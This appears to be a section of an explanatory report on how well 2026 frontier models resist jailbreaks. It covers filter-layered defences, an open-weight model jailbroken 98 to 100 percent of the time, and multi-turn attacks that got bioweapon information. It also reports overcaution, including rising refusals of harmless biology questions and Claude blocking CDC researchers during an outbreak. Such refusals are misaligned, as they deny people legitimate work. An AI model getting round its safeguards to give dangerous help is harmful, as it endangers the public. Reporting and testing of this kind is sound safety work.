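A researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the researcher's examples hadn't come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic also reviewed recent use and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce truly dangerous content. This is the company's own judgement, and it depends on how much detail counts as dangerous.

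### Protection inside and outside the model

FAR.AI attributes the strongest results to more than a year of investment in layered defences. OpenAI's card reports jailbreak results for its models without the filters used in its products, which suggests how much the outer layers may contribute. Without those filters, GPT-5.6 Sol withstood only 5.8 percent of the high-risk biology prompts that other models had written specifically to defeat earlier GPT models. FAR.AI, however, found no universal jailbreak when it tested the model through OpenAI's public service with the filters in place. The two tests used different attacks, so they don't show exactly how much the filters helped, but the model's own refusals evidently weren't enough to stop a determined attacker.

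Newer models resist attacks much better on their own. Astra withstood 97.3 percent of the same biology attacks and GPT-6 Sol 85.8 percent. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in training, which is some evidence that the improvement extends to unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI also had four private organizations test Astra with its full safeguards. The testers could see which safeguards blocked them, which ordinary users can't, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

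The gains came with a small increase in unnecessary refusals. On harmless biology questions, the refusal rate rose from 1.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.2 percent for Astra and 3.6 percent for GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI warns that some of GPT-6 Luna's better jailbreak scores may also reflect a general tendency to refuse.

Companies can offer the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. A good result for Fable on a jailbreak test therefore wouldn't necessarily apply to Mythos.

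Outer layers offer less protection when a developer releases a model's weights, because anyone who runs the model can leave those layers out. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, in May 2026 (*Security Stress Test*, 2026). It refused every harmful request made plainly, but attacks succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every area tested. An evaluation that used only plain requests would have missed this weakness.

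The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. DeepSeek can train a safer successor, but it can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. The damage is somewhat limited because the model is less capable than the best ones. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind them. That delay gives others time to prepare, but it doesn't make the released model harder to misuse.

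### Longer conversations

In *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, Constantin (July 2026) reported that Cisco researchers had got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation and obtained information about biological weapons. Success rates reached 88 percent, and no model resisted completely.

This doesn't contradict FAR.AI's results for Claude and GPT. FAR.AI's follow-up messages couldn't respond to the model's answers, as a person can. The two tests may also have used different standards for success. FAR.AI counted an answer only if it was specific enough to help someone carry out the harmful task, and information about biological weapons can range from textbook history to practical instructions. An 88 percent success rate is much more worrying if the answers gave practical instructions.

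Stricter safeguards could block more of these conversations, but current ones already stop some legitimate work. Constantin also reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve.
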